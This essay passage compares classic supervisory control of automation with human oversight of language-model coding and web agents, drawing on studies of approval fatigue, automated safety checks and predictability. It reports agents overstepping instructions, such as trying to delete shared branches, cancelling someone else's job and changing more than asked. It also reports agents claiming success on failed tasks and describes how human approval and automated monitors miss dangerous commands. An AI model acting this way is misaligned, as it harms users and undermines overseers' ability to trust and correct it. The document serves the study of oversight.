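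The evidence the committee reviews also gives little support to a simple compromise between manual control and full automation. Intermediate levels of automation improved situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to prevent out-of-the-loop problems. The committee also cites a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected awareness, while the share of time under automatic control mainly affected workload. A designer who adjusts only the level may therefore change awareness without changing workload much.

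The committee accepted that Playbook's plays can reduce workload, but called for research on their effect on situation awareness. An operator who uses short instructions can line up many tasks in advance, and may be less likely to notice when one of them needs attention. Suppose an operator calls six plays in two minutes, and each runs for 20 minutes. If the third goes wrong after 15 minutes, the operator has to remember what it was supposed to do while the other five are still in progress. Experience might help, but testing this would require professionals who had used plays for months.

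## Do the same costs appear when people delegate to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out instructions given in ordinary language. It acts through software tools, for example by editing files, running commands or using a web browser. A developer can ask one to fix a bug and leave it to find the faulty code, change it and test the result. This gives the agent a lot of authority but very little detail about the task.

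Such instructions are easy to give, because the user doesn't have to learn a library of plays or click through menus, but they are also ambiguous. Unlike in Playbook, the user and agent have no shared task model that defines what an instruction includes and which choices it leaves open. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. When another user wrote "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

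### The work of supervising an agent

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. The most demanding activities were reviewing code they hadn't written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the result was correct and complete.

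These answers are compatible because the first concerns the whole job and the second concerns only the work of dealing with the automation. But developers may overestimate the saving. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

In the survey, 38 percent of developers said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

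Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other needed 29.6 percent. Perhaps the second system needed less review because its errors were easier to predict.

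Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. In Miller's terms, these users were moving from approval authority to override authority.

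Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The interruptions may also have a simpler cause, since a user who no longer sees approval requests can stop an unwanted action only by interrupting. The comparison is also partly between different people, because users who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Anthropic's use of Claude Code is a possible counterexample to the claim that more competent automation increases workload or is less predictable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But staff may have spent more time reading the agent's output, which is part of their workload too. The figures also don't show whether staff could predict what the agent would do.

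### When approval becomes a habit

Requiring approval makes an agent easier to predict only if the user reads the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real developers might be more careful, but this doesn't explain why attention fell so much within a session.

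Approving requests this way takes a lot of time for each dangerous command caught. If each request takes three seconds and one in a thousand is dangerous, a user who catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands has to spend roughly six hours answering about 7,350 requests to catch one.

Users treat plans differently from permission requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan appears once and describes the whole task, while a permission request covers a single command whose purpose may be hard to see. Some users may also reject a plan because reading it gave them a better idea.

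Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Among developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, but the difference was not significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Granting autonomy and checking less closely both saved effort, but these developers probably knew less about what the agent was doing.

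Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which is a form of adaptive automation. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 2.4 percent of those with the automated check and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

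The results suggest that a better design can reduce both workload and the most damaging surprises. But a check that blocks dangerous actions does not help the user predict which of many harmless actions the agent will choose.

### Does involving the user improve results?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) varied how much users took part in an agent's planning and execution. In a simulation, 248 participants worked with the agent on six everyday tasks. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each step, do both, or do neither.

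| Average result | Agent alone | User checks steps | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results, all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Setting an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Exchanging currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Planning a trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Overall, user involvement did not significantly change how often the result was correct. It helped when the agent made a mistake the user could fix. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them unless someone split the step. In the trip task, the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so checking the steps helped but editing the plan didn't. The alarm plan was already correct, and users who edited it made it worse.

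Involvement also increased participants' workload. Editing plans raised NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking steps raised ratings of effort. Yet participants did not rate the agent as significantly more understandable or predictable. These ratings are subjective, but they suggest that the extra work did little to make the agent more predictable.

The agent in this experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was far weaker than current models, and this affects how useful editing is. If users repair 10 percent of bad plans and spoil 20 percent of good ones, roughly as happened with the currency and alarm tasks, editing improves results only when fewer than a third of the plans are already good. Asking users to edit every plan therefore becomes less worthwhile as agents improve, unless users also get better at telling good plans from bad ones.

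Microsoft Research obtained a larger benefit with an agent that asks for help selectively. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that shows the user an editable plan, waits for approval, and asks for help only after its own attempts fail. The researchers tested it on 162 questions that required web searches, files or code. It answered 30.3 percent correctly when working alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user who had extra information about each question. It asked that user for help in only 10 percent of the tasks.

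The simulated user was another language model with access to a human-written solution plan. It also gave feedback on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of tasks, so the improvement didn't come only from the agent's occasional requests for help. More importantly, a simulated user doesn't get tired or overlook things. The experiment shows that well-informed help is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much work a person would have to do to provide it.

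Real users of the same system often missed errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people three tasks to run at once. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two.

In a later study, also with 12 people, the researchers tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed errors were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still concerning because wrongly confident users have no reason to check further.

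The timing of a person's involvement can matter too. *HAS-Bench* (2026) includes 13 tasks that agents completed under one form of human participation but failed under another. A language model classified these failures, attributing seven to the human stepping in too early, six to redundant or distracting input, and none to misleading information from the human.

### Can users foresee what a capable agent will do?

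People can foresee a system's results more easily if it succeeds or fails consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate its chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

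The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be correct. A drop of some kind was inevitable, because one mistake in 16 counts as a failure. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are spread at random, its chance of 16 correct answers is

0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 61 percent.

The actual figure was higher because the errors were concentrated on particular questions.

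The results show that users can't always rely on a model to do what it is capable of doing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster models, could both produce at least one correct answer in every group. But the average chance of getting all 16 right was 92 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 57 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user can get correct answers to the same questions from a less consistent model by checking every answer and asking again when one is wrong, but this increases the user's workload.

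Checking only the doubtful answers would take less work, but three findings suggest that users will struggle to identify them. First, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and not on others. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, nobody can predict better than chance whether its next answer will be right, however well they know the model. Training users can't remove this uncertainty, whereas a pilot who learned all of a flight computer's fixed rules and had the same data could predict its behavior perfectly.

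Second, success on one task gave limited assurance about a very similar one. When one of the 12 best models had any failures in a group of four variants, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Third, people's sense of a task's difficulty was a misleading guide to the models' accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the tasks the models got wrong most often.

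Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, so errors were more common than on typical easy questions. The models answered single questions without tools, and no users tried to predict the answers. The results therefore give an upper limit on how well anyone could predict these models, but they don't show how well people do predict them.

More capable models can also be more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92 percent was up from 83 percent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the same questions, which counts against the claim that greater ability always makes a machine less predictable. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that better capability doesn't automatically bring better reliability. People may also use more capable agents for longer tasks. If each step independently goes as the user expects 99 percent of the time, a 100-step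 task will go entirely as expected only 37 percent of the time.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that participants generally didn't know what to expect when they sent an agent an instruction, a problem it calls "prompt gambling". Some thought they had to break the task into steps and have the agent do one at a time, which would make its behavior easier to follow but would be much more work for them.

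### Instructions without a shared task model

Older ideas about supervising automation still describe much of how people delegate to agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from Sheridan's account of supervisory control to study how developers supervise coding agents. As with Playbook, users can give more or less detail, ask to approve actions, or watch and intervene. Developers also seem to give agents a habitual amount of autonomy, like the operators who kept a favorite level of automation. Differences between developers explained 28 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2 percent.

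The framework assumes that a subordinate understands an instruction and reports when it can't comply, as Playbook's planner did. Language-model agents aren't guaranteed to do either, so the framework fits them less well. In the survey, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked. Adding a sentence of detail to an instruction takes little effort, but it may reduce uncertainty less than a stipulation does in Playbook.

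Agents also fail without reporting it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, in one set of tasks involving personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion had signaled success in 75.8 percent of their failures. A user who waits for the agent to report a problem would miss most of these failures.

Magentic-UI's editable plan partly replaces the missing task model, since the user and the agent agree on a list of steps for the task. But the lists were short, with a median of two steps in three of the four sets of test tasks, so they left many details unspecified. An agent can also ask when an instruction is unclear, as 57 percent of the surveyed developers wanted. The user then doesn't have to anticipate every ambiguity, but has to be available to answer. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

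When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were about making agents' actions limited, visible or reversible. Being able to reverse an action makes a surprise easier to fix, though it doesn't make the action easier to foresee. In the earlier drone example, an instruction takes five seconds and a surprise takes two minutes to deal with, so delegating a decision saves time only if the user can foresee the agent's choice about 96 percent of the time. If an undo button cuts the two minutes to 20 seconds, the threshold falls to 75 percent.

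Users may be able to undo most agent actions, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of those on its public programming interface were irreversible. But users can undo only the errors they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure they had identified from 163,487 online posts. The users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.
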